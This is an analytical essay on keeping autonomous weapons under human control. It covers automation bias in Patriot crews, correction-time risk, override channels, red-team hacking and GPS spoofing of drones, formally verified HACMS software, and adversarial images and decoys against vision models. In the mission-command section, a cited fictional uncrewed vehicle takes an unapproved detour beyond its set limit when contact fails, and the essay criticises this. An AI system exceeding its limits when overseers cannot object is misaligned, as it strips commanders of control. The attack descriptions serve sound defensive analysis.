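False tracks were a wider problem in the campaign. In a news report in the AI Incident Database, a witness at a Patriot command post recalls that the operators were staring at their screens when a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

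The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls behind the shootdowns: the encrypted friend-or-foe system performed poorly, air-defence units did not share what they saw, and the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic. The protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board still judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

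Those figures show why even a very accurate classifier needs checking. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Yet two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is only about one in 20,000. Because there are so many more aircraft than missiles, a system that almost never mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms. The computer's low overall error rate was therefore the wrong statistic for deciding whether to trust it when the symbol for a missile appeared.

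After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That made another mistake less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Hawley writes that, luckily, no more missiles came. His *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which the Army added later. It requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so an order to get ready no longer sets off a launch.

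### Why people are poor monitors

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defence chief, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had given its crews a job that people do badly. Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch for errors, which weakened the skills and awareness they would need to step in.

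Automation bias, or trusting a computer too readily, can lead people to miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. Hawley's team found it among the Patriot crews but traced it to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to encounter friendly jets. The mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley had warned about it in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew at the controls is in practice fully automated.

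The Patriot record cannot show how much difference the automation made, because nobody ran the same engagements without it, but experiments can compare people working with and without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, about two-thirds of its users followed it, although reliable instruments contradicted it. Students are not trained crews, so the percentages do not carry over to a Patriot battery, but both kinds of error appear in Hawley's account.

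Knowledge of the technology seems to help, though perhaps not at first. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable, so a short course might make a crew too trusting. The results fit Hawley's complaint that the Army drilled crews in procedures without keeping them in the job long enough to become experts.

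The difficulty grows when one person supervises many machines. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, they performed worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

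To see what that threshold implies, suppose each weapon needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes. Eight weapons would keep the operator busy 53% of the time, and 11 would raise that to 73%. But this assumes the demands are spread out. If a fault makes 11 weapons need attention at once, the operator doesn't get to the last one for 200 seconds. The participants in the experiment were redirecting missiles that worked, so 16 is a poor guide to how many failing weapons one person could stop.

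### Damage before correction

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policy on autonomous weapons, built a theory of their risk around the time it takes to correct a failure. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) defines risk as the probability of a failure together with its consequences. The consequences depend on how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops on its own. That damage depends on the weapon's targets and surroundings, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes.

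If a weapon fires every 10 seconds and its first shot hits a wrong target, an operator who needs 45 seconds to react will be too late to prevent four more engagements, at 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. Scharre expects an error or a security hole in one unit to exist in all identical units, because they run the same software. Twenty units with the same fault would make eighty more engagements in that time. Twenty soldiers are less likely to all make the same mistake in the same minute.

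The total of 80 applies if one command stops every unit at once. If the operator has to stop them one by one, at 10-second intervals, the first unit makes four more engagements and the last makes 23, for a total of 270. Faster reactions reduce the damage, and so do design limits that work without a reaction. With a 45-second delay and a single stop command, firing every 30 seconds instead of every 10 would cut the 80 further engagements to 20. Loading each unit with only two rounds would have the same effect.

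Scharre argues that requiring a person to approve each engagement creates a natural fail-safe. The person may realise only after the first wrong attack that it was a mistake, but can then refuse to approve the next. A supervisor who can only interrupt offers less protection, because the weapon keeps firing while the supervisor works out what is wrong. Scharre compares this to handing a distracted passenger the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, which gives only an illusion of control.

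Military decisions have followed similar reasoning. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from CNAS, the Washington think tank that also published Scharre's paper, describes LOCAAS, a small American munition designed to search about 62 square miles for missile launchers. LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they feared unintended engagements, especially over larger areas and longer searches. The US Navy did field CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that could release a torpedo at a submarine without supervision. Nobody could correct CAPTOR quickly, but it could do little unintended damage because it listened only for submarines, there were no civilian objects nearby, and friendly crews knew where it was.

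### When people make the mistake

An obvious reply to Scharre is that humans also kill the wrong people. According to an analysis cited by CNAS, mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and human operators made most of those mistakes. CNAS also cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. CNAS blames overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have helped. The case for that is fairly strong, since the ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending.

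The American research organisation CNA (2018) argues that UN talks should focus on preventing inadvertent engagements rather than on human control as a process. If a machine makes fewer wrongful attacks than a person would, a rule that keeps a person in the decision could lead to more deaths.

Scharre concedes that people err and sometimes commit atrocities. His argument is about how errors accumulate, which an average error rate does not show. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a weapon needing human approval makes one wrong attack in every 50 missions, while an autonomous one fails once in 1,000 missions but makes 20 wrong attacks when it does. Each makes 20 wrong attacks over 1,000 missions, but the autonomous weapon makes all of them on one day, perhaps against an ally or during a crisis, before anybody has learned from the first. A commander could reasonably prefer the weapon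 that needs approval. But if the autonomous weapon failed only once in 100,000 missions, insisting on approval would be hard to defend on safety grounds alone. Nobody has published failure rates that would show which comparison is realistic.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes his own mistaken decision to fire in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts also suggested it. Ramos authorised fire, which wounded two American Rangers. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. He thinks autonomy may work in less cluttered settings, such as structured airspace. The Patriot cases make that exception look too generous, because the classifier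 failed in Iraqi airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

People in Ramos's team and the Patriot batteries made a similar mistake by becoming more confident when several reports agreed. A human check therefore protects people mainly when the checker has information the machine has not already used and enough time to weigh it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute but little independent information.

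### Command instead of control

Some researchers would no longer require human control over each action. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control assumes close supervision, which needs a steady communications link and slows decisions. They would treat the machine more like a subordinate under "mission command", a doctrine in which the commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. The commander and the military organisation would remain responsible whether or not anyone could intervene.

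This describes a weapon that cannot be recalled more accurately than "supervised" does. It also draws attention to what people must decide before launch, when Scharre would want them to limit the possible damage. But Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust that mission command relies on does not apply to machines, and that a machine's ability to follow a commander's intent or use initiative depends on the context. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the officer's intent was clear enough to a human listener, but the launcher responded to a change of status.

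Their own fictional example shows the danger more clearly. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle, which must report back with a recommendation if a change of route will add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle requests approval, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because that serves the larger aim of saving the soldier. The commander approves once the detour is under way, and the authors present this as mission command working.

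That rule may be right for an ambulance, but it would let a weapon exceed its limits just when nobody could object. If the order were to attack only within a certain area, attacking a target just outside it might seem to serve the commander's intent equally well. On Scharre's account, control depends more on the limits as correction becomes slower, so they should be hardest to relax when contact is lost. "Human command" could meet that requirement if some limits were absolute, but the weapon would then have less of the initiative that the proposal is meant to allow.

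### An override that needs a channel

A stop order sent by radio may not get through when the operator needs it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) includes this risk in a score for human control over cyber weapons. A weapon gets 0 for override if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting requires a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. The paper also derives a minimum override score of 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With the paper's illustrative value of 15 for R, the minimum is about 0.93, so a weapon that scores 0.5 because its only override depends on such a channel is well below the minimum.

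Half marks are a convention, and the real value depends on when the channel fails. A radio link may work 90% of the time over a year, mostly because nobody interferes with it in quiet weeks. But operators are most likely to need an override in combat, when an enemy has a strong reason to jam the link. Suppose they need to stop a weapon on 100 occasions, 20 in quiet conditions where the link works 95% of the time and 80 under jamming where it works 30% of the time. They succeed 19 times in quiet conditions and 24 times under jamming, for a total of 43. Based on the annual average, they would have expected 90. Damage to the weapon can also cut the link when operators need it, if the same damage causes a malfunction and breaks the antenna.

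An override that is always available is useful only if the operator has enough time to use it. Nayak and colleagues score availability and time separately and add the scores, so a weapon can get full marks for availability even if nobody could use the override before the harm was done. Multiplying the two scores would avoid this, because the result would be close to zero if the override were unavailable or the operator had too little time.

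Few weapons far from their operators can have an override that is always available. A crew beside a ship's gun can cut its firing circuit by hand, but stopping LOCAAS would have required a data link, which CNAS says would have added cost and new vulnerabilities. Such a link is still worth having if it sometimes saves a life, as long as commanders do not launch longer or wider missions because they expect to be able to recall the weapon. They can guard against this by limiting the area, duration and ammunition as though no stop order will arrive.

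## How an adversary can take over or mislead a weapon

A radio receiver that lets operators recall a weapon also gives an enemy a way to send it false orders. An enemy can also influence what the weapon does by changing what its cameras and satellite receivers pick up. People call nearly all of this "hacking", though watching a drone's video feed is very different from flying the drone. The table separates five kinds of interference.

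| Interference | What the attacker gains | Whether the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Listening in | Knowledge of what the weapon sees, where it is or what its orders are | Almost never, because receiving a signal leaves no trace |
| Blocking, by jamming or by flooding a receiver with messages | Orders, video or navigation data do not arrive | Usually, though it can look like a fault |
| Deceiving the sensors, by spoofing, decoys or altered images | Influence over the weapon's behaviour, without the power to give it orders | Often only when the weapon is already in the wrong place |
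| Seizing command | The power to give orders | Yes, if the weapon stops responding; perhaps not, if the attacker also controls the operator's screen |
| Corrupting software or parts before delivery | Whatever the hidden change allows, at a time the attacker chooses | Probably not until the attacker uses it |

Only seizing command of a weapon is a takeover by definition. Corrupted software can lead to one if it accepts an outsider's orders, but it may only make the weapon fail. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), an analyst for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, treats usurped control as the worst result of a cyber attack and warns that a compromised weapon might act against its own forces. Undetected deception can be nearly as bad, because an operator whose screen looks normal will keep relying on it, whereas one who loses contact with a drone can warn other people.

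If a weapon sends nothing back, like the Russian drones without antennas that struck Zaporizhzhia, its operator cannot notice any interference after launch. It also has no radio link through which anyone could take control of it.

### What happened in the known cases

In December 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded live video from American Predator drones with commercial software that cost about $26. US troops had found the recordings on captured laptops. The video link was unencrypted, and American officials had known about the weakness since the Bosnian war in the 1990s. The militants could learn which places the drones were watching, but officials said there was no evidence that the militants had controlled a drone or interfered with a flight.

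Two years later, Wired reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which crews flew armed drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. According to Wired, the malware recorded pilots' keystrokes and kept coming back after technicians removed it. The Air Force replied that it was a common program for stealing passwords, on a support network separate from the flight controls, and that pilots had stayed in control of their aircraft throughout. Nobody has shown that the malware was meant to target drones, but the case shows that malware can reach a military network with no direct connection to the internet, for example on the portable drives that staff use to carry data between machines.

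The most famous case is also the hardest to interpret. In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, and said its electronic-warfare unit had brought the aircraft down. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's communications and then fed it false satellite-positioning data, so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction, and both governments had reasons to prefer their own version.

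The drone's good condition fits the engineer's story, since an aircraft that fails in flight usually breaks up on landing. But some glide down intact, and when Iran displayed the drone, it covered the underside, where a rough landing would have left damage. Military aircraft can also use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate than civilian ones, and can check their position against onboard motion sensors. The public record shows that Iran obtained the drone, but not how. Even by the engineer's account, Iran misled the drone's navigation system but could not send the drone commands.

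Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin showed in June 2012 that this kind of deception can work. At White Sands in New Mexico, with the US government watching, they sent false GPS signals to a small civilian helicopter drone from about half a mile away, without touching its command link. The signals made the drone seem to be rising, so its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. But the drone relied on unencrypted civilian GPS, so we can't conclude much from the demonstration about whether the same approach would have worked on an RQ-170.

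Spoofing has since become routine in war. Ukraine's air force reported that Russia launched 188 drones on the night of 25 November 2024. It said it shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, while five flew to Belarus. Russia has no reason to attack its own ally, so spoofing is a plausible explanation for those five. The figure of 95 is harder to interpret because it may combine losses from jamming, spoofing and ordinary faults, and may include unarmed decoys. The missing drones could still have caused harm, since a misled armed drone carries its explosives wherever it comes down.

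The clearest recent case of tampering before delivery involved communication devices rather than a weapon system. In September 2024, pagers and then hand-held radios belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon, killing dozens of people and wounding thousands. Israel had hidden explosives in the devices before Hezbollah bought them. Many members had carried the pagers for months without noticing anything, even though their work made them suspicious. An army that buys cameras or circuit boards for thousands of drones has the same problem of inspecting parts that appear to work.

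### What testers found in American weapons

Public cases include only attacks that somebody noticed and revealed. The best source for a less selective picture is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on tests in which teams working for the Pentagon attacked its own weapons during development. Nearly all the major programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job.

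The testers mostly used simple tools. One two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams got in by looking up default passwords that nobody had changed.

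Operators often failed to notice intrusions, so the right-hand column of the table seems optimistic. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the system's operators suspected nothing because it often crashed anyway. In another case, the software detected the intruders, but people had stopped paying attention to its warning light because it was always red.

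Developers did not always fix the flaws that testers found. In one programme, they had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the remaining ones to take control again. Flaws are harder to fix in a weapon than in an office computer, because a faulty update can bring down an aircraft. Officials in one programme had to install updates within 21 days of release, but fully testing an update could take months.

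Some officials objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied, according to GAO, that a real enemy has far more time and money. One test team had just 41 hours with a system. The tests also generally left out counterfeit parts and industrial control equipment, so the true number of flaws was probably higher than the tests found. But GAO examined weapons in development, whose makers could still fix problems before combat use. The findings do not show what share of weapons in service an enemy could seize.

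Later evidence is mixed. GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more cyber testing, but that some weapon contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when officials awarded them. The same year, the DOD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that officials regularly analysed cyber threats to the weapons it examined and updated the weapons' requirements. This is a sensible process, but it is weaker evidence of security than a test in which attackers try to get in and fail.

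The most recent reports suggest that cyber testing is increasingly late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes were completing cyber assessments before the milestones those assessments are meant to inform. Among programmes on a faster development route, only four of 19 had completed or planned the recommended assessments on time. The B-52 bomber's engine and radar upgrades will each undergo two important cyber tests only after production has started, when repairs cost more. Most programmes also lacked a strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every user and device, including those already inside its network.

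The office that oversees weapon testing has meanwhile shrunk. According to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, then partially recovered to 45 by January 2026. Posts for cyber assessment went from ten to five and then back to nine. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, in some cases because testing had finished or the programme had been cancelled. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, staff reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing. GAO found a greater risk that problems would go undetected, but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected problem.

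### Keys, seals and partitions

Encryption would have protected the Predator's video by making it unreadable to anyone without the key. Orders also need authentication, which lets the weapon check who sent them. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the weapon repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. A random guess at a 64-bit code succeeds about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Each message also needs a serial number or a time, so that the weapon can reject a genuine order that someone has recorded and sent again.

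After that, an enemy will usually find it easier to steal the key than to guess the code. Giving every weapon its own key limits the damage from one theft. Anti-tamper hardware makes theft harder, for instance by erasing keys when somebody opens the case. This delays an enemy, but a government with a captured weapon and a good laboratory may eventually get past it.

Designers can also divide a weapon's software into separate compartments, so that someone who breaks into the camera does not reach the flight controls. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. The Department of Defense also tells the armed services to make any AI in these weapons resilient against "adversarial attacks and spoofing", but does not specify how resilient it must be.

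### The HACMS helicopter

The compartments stay separate only if the software that isolates them works. In the 2010s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to find out whether engineers could prove that this software works. Unlike testing, which checks a program on some inputs, a formal proof shows that the program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. A computer checks each step of the proof.

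The researchers used a hobbyist's quadcopter with an extra computer and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Professional hackers, known as the red team, attacked both at the start of the project. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the hackers broke into the quadcopter easily and the helicopter in less than an hour. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

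Each aircraft had a flight computer that flew it and a mission computer that communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The mission computer was the weak point because an attacker who broke into any part of its software could reach the rest. The researchers therefore ran that software on seL4, a very small operating-system core of about 10,000 lines of code, with a proof that a program in one compartment cannot change data in another unless the design allows it.

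Over three 18-month phases, engineers moved the helicopter's old software into compartments and then replaced the most sensitive parts. They wrote the new parts in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many of the memory errors hackers exploit. They left the camera on ordinary, unproven software and assumed someone would break into it. A separate component checked every order from the ground and passed only the authenticated ones to the flight computer.

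DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter. The team had the designs, the source code and the results of the researchers' own analysis, but it failed. The researchers then let the team start inside the camera's software compartment with full administrator rights, and it could not get out. In February 2017 they repeated the attack in flight over Arizona with people on board. Rogue camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and a virus arrived through a USB device. The attackers disabled some minor systems but did not affect the flight.

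In its final report, the red team described the aircraft as "resilient against most forms of attack", and it found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts. In a later demonstration at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, attackers hijacked an ordinary quadcopter through its camera but could not do the same to the HACMS version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

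This is unusually good evidence, mainly because the red team had so much help. Officials had complained to GAO about well-informed testers in other tests, but HACMS withstood a red team with that advantage. DARPA also says that nobody has hacked the system since, but this is weaker evidence because few people get the chance to attack a military helicopter. The project covered two aircraft, and its favourable findings apply only to the parts that engineers rebuilt. Still, Boeing's own staff did most of the work on the helicopter, which suggests that ordinary manufacturers could use the method.

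### What the proof leaves out

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. Anyone who steals that user's identity can therefore do the same, and the researchers saw no straightforward remedy. They also accepted that anyone can jam a radio, so the software could not guarantee that genuine orders would arrive. It could guarantee only that it would reject unauthorised orders and promptly carry out the genuine ones it received.

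The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as its manual describes and that the cryptography is strong. The helicopter's flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers thought acceptable because the mission computer shielded it from the outside world. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the researchers relied on an informal argument to link their separate proofs to the security of the whole aircraft.

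A proof about software cannot show that the data the software receives is true. If a perfectly secure drone receives a false satellite position, it will carry out its genuine orders in the wrong place. Designers can add a rule that compares the satellite position with readings from motion sensors, and prove that the software applies it, but the protection still depends on how well the rule distinguishes false signals from normal errors.

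Learned vision models are even harder to prove correct, because a proof needs a specification and nobody can write one for the appearance of a tank. Researchers can sometimes prove a narrower claim, for example that no tiny change to one photograph will alter the model's answer. But the original answer may be wrong, and an enemy can make larger changes, such as parking a tank under a net.

HACMS avoided this problem because the helicopter did not need its camera to fly safely, whereas some autonomous weapons need a camera to find targets. Confining the vision model to a compartment would stop an attacker from using it to reach the flight controls, but the rest of the weapon would still have to act on the model's output. In 2025 Collins Aerospace ran unmodified software for a group of surveillance drones in a sealed compartment on seL4, using real hardware in a simulated mission. With such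 a compartment, a small proven program could block any instruction to leave a permitted area or to fire after a set time, but it could not determine whether the object in the picture was a tank.

### Altered images and decoys

A vision model converts an image into numbers and calculates a score for each possible label. Someone who can study the model can look for changes to an object that raise the score of a wrong label, even if a person would barely notice them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye et al., 2018) describes a 3D-printed toy turtle that a standard model labelled a rifle from most angles. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a model classified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85% of video frames from a moving car.

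These results do not carry over directly to a battlefield. The researchers knew a lot about the models they were attacking, whereas an enemy may have to work from a captured weapon or a similar model. Dust, distance and changing light can stop a printed pattern from working, and a weapon with infrared or radar sensors does not rely on the camera image alone. But an enemy with time can test a pattern on captured drones until it works, and the weapons' owner may not know this has happened.

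Cruder tricks may matter more. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* describes a DARPA test in which US Marines tried to approach a camera system that had been trained for days to detect them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them because it had learned to recognise people walking, and they did not look like that. Hall attributes such failures to a lack of common sense, since machines have no general knowledge to check odd data against.

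Armies have applied the same idea to valuable equipment. Satellite images from 2023 onwards showed Russian bombers with car tyres spread over their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it difficult for many vision models to recognise an aeroplane. Ukrainian drones hit bombers with tyres on them in June 2025, but the attack was a poor test of the tyres because human pilots were watching video from many of the drones.

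Decoys also fool people. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had attracted at least ten Russian cruise missiles after Russian drone crews mistook them for real launchers. But a person who learns about the decoys can immediately start checking for tracks or a crew, whereas an autonomous weapon will keep attacking them until somebody retrains its model.

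A decoy that wastes a missile mainly costs money. Deception is more dangerous when it makes a weapon attack the wrong people, for instance when an enemy puts a captured radar beside a hospital or makes an ambulance match a target profile. A tracking drone whose operator chose the target is less vulnerable to this kind of deception, because a person has looked at the object first. DARPA's SABER programme, announced in 2025, is building a red team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic conditions, as the HACMS team did with conventional software. There is no equivalent of the HACMS result for a vision model.

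### One flaw in every weapon

Whoever finds a security hole shared by many drones, the kind that worries Scharre, may be able to use it on a thousand of them at once. Comparing a hacked weapon to a disloyal soldier therefore doesn't work for these holes, though it does for a single drone whose key has been stolen.

An enemy who tries to recruit 100 drone pilots will probably be discovered. If each pilot independently has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An enemy who finds a flaw in 100 identical drones does not have to approach anybody, and can keep the flaw secret until the day of a battle. Soldiers can also refuse an order that seems insane, or arrest the colleague who gives it, while identical drones will all accept the same false order.

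An army could run different software on different parts of its fleet, which makes losing the whole fleet less likely but losing part of it more likely. If every drone runs the same version, and that version has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the army has a 10% chance of losing every drone. With four independent versions of the same quality, the chance that all four are flawed falls to one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 34%. The average loss is the same. A commander who can survive losing a quarter of the fleet, but not all of it, should prefer four versions, if the army can afford to maintain them and they do not all rely on the same purchased components.

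When drones share software, a single update can repair them all, much faster than anyone could correct a thousand disloyal soldiers. But GAO noted that some deployed systems can receive updates only when they return to particular locations. The update channel also needs strong protection, since an enemy who gained control of it could corrupt the whole fleet at once.

### Cheaper attackers and weaker codes

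All of these defences look better when skilled attackers are scarce. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and more accessible, and that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A few days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

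The companies' letter was about hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. A weapon differs from these targets because it may have no internet connection and may run software that outsiders cannot obtain. Neither the letter nor OpenAI's announcement shows that an AI model could take over a weapon.

GAO's testers usually had days or weeks, while officials noted that a determined enemy might spend months or years. That difference would matter more if a machine could do much of the hacking, because long attacks would then cost less.

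Contractors' offices, maintenance laptops and supply networks are probably easier to reach than a missile, and an attacker could use them to corrupt software before delivery. Defenders can run AI models on their own code to find flaws before attackers do, but this helps only if they repair those flaws. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws it knew about.

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in the kind of cryptography that authentication depends on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two advances in July, neither of which affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. The other improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

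A more serious announcement followed on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

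The statement names no algorithms and does not mention weapons, so it is not evidence that any weapon is vulnerable. It is relevant to designs like HACMS, whose proofs assume strong cryptography. If that assumption failed for a particular weapon, the weapon could accept a forged order as genuine even though all its software met its specification. The owner would then have to replace the authentication method. This is fairly easy if the method is ordinary software and the weapon returns to base, but much harder if it is built into a chip in thousands of missiles that armies expect to store for decades.

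## What a weapon does when its link is cut

Even a weapon that uses cryptography to reject forged orders may not receive genuine ones. Engineers therefore have to decide its lost-link behaviour in advance, meaning what it will do when its operators cannot reach it.

Leaving out the link would protect the weapon from jamming and from takeover by radio, but nobody could then recall it. Engineers can instead make links harder to jam, for example by switching rapidly between frequencies or by flying a second drone as a relay. Shield AI, an American company, says its reconnaissance drone kept working in a Ukrainian trial while seven powerful jammers ran at once. But no operator can be sure a link will hold against a jammer the enemy has not yet used.

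The weapon's software often cannot determine why orders have stopped. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, recalls pilots losing contact because a hill or building was in the way, because two drones were using the same channel, or because their own side had switched on a jammer. Satellite links also fail, and Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reports that interruptions to Starlink, a satellite internet service, were threatening Ukraine's progress against jet-powered drones. The same loss of signal may call for different responses. A drone behind a hill should probably fly on for a few seconds, while one whose operator has been killed should perhaps come down.

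### Is a weapon without a link unhackable?

People sometimes argue that autonomous weapons can't be hacked, because hackers reach weapons by radio and autonomous weapons don't need a radio.

Many autonomous weapons do have a link, however. A weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets, even if it exchanges messages with its operators throughout. Less autonomous drones often keep their links too. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module that lets the pilot make small corrections after the drone has locked on, as long as the signal lasts. A satellite-navigation receiver is also a radio and can pick up false signals. Autonomy therefore allows designers to leave out the command receiver, but they still have to choose to do so.

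Removing a weapon's command receiver shuts out forged orders, replayed orders and floods of messages, which is a real gain in security. But radio is only one route of attack. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons lists other possible causes of failure, including spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. All of these can affect a weapon with no command receiver.

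Isolating a weapon can make an earlier intrusion more harmful. If a hidden change in the software takes effect during flight, the weapon's operators get no warning from it and cannot send a correction. Removing the command link only prevents attackers from taking over the weapon through that link. The owner can no longer recall the weapon, and still has to protect the factory, the maintenance laptop and the sensors.

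### Return, wait, land, self-destruct or carry on

Designers of weapons that have a link can choose among five main responses to losing it. An enemy who knows which response they chose can exploit it.

| Response | What it requires | What an enemy can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Working navigation and enough battery | Jamming turns back attacks, a false position can bring the weapon down elsewhere, and its route may reveal the launch site |
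| Wait for the link to come back | An aircraft that can circle or hover | The weapon uses up its battery and is easier to shoot down |
| Land | A safe place to come down | The weapon itself, with its explosives, software and perhaps its keys |
| Destroy itself | A reliable fuse | A radio signal is enough to destroy the weapon, and the blast may hurt people below |
| Carry on with the attack | A target or search area set before the link failed | Decoys work better, because no person can check the picture or call off the attack |

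Designers can combine these responses. A drone might wait for 30 seconds, then return, and land if its battery runs low. Designers can also make a captured drone harder to reuse. VGI-9, for example, requires a PIN before each mission to activate its targeting function. But an enemy who captures a few drones, or just watches them under jamming, may soon learn how they respond to a lost link.

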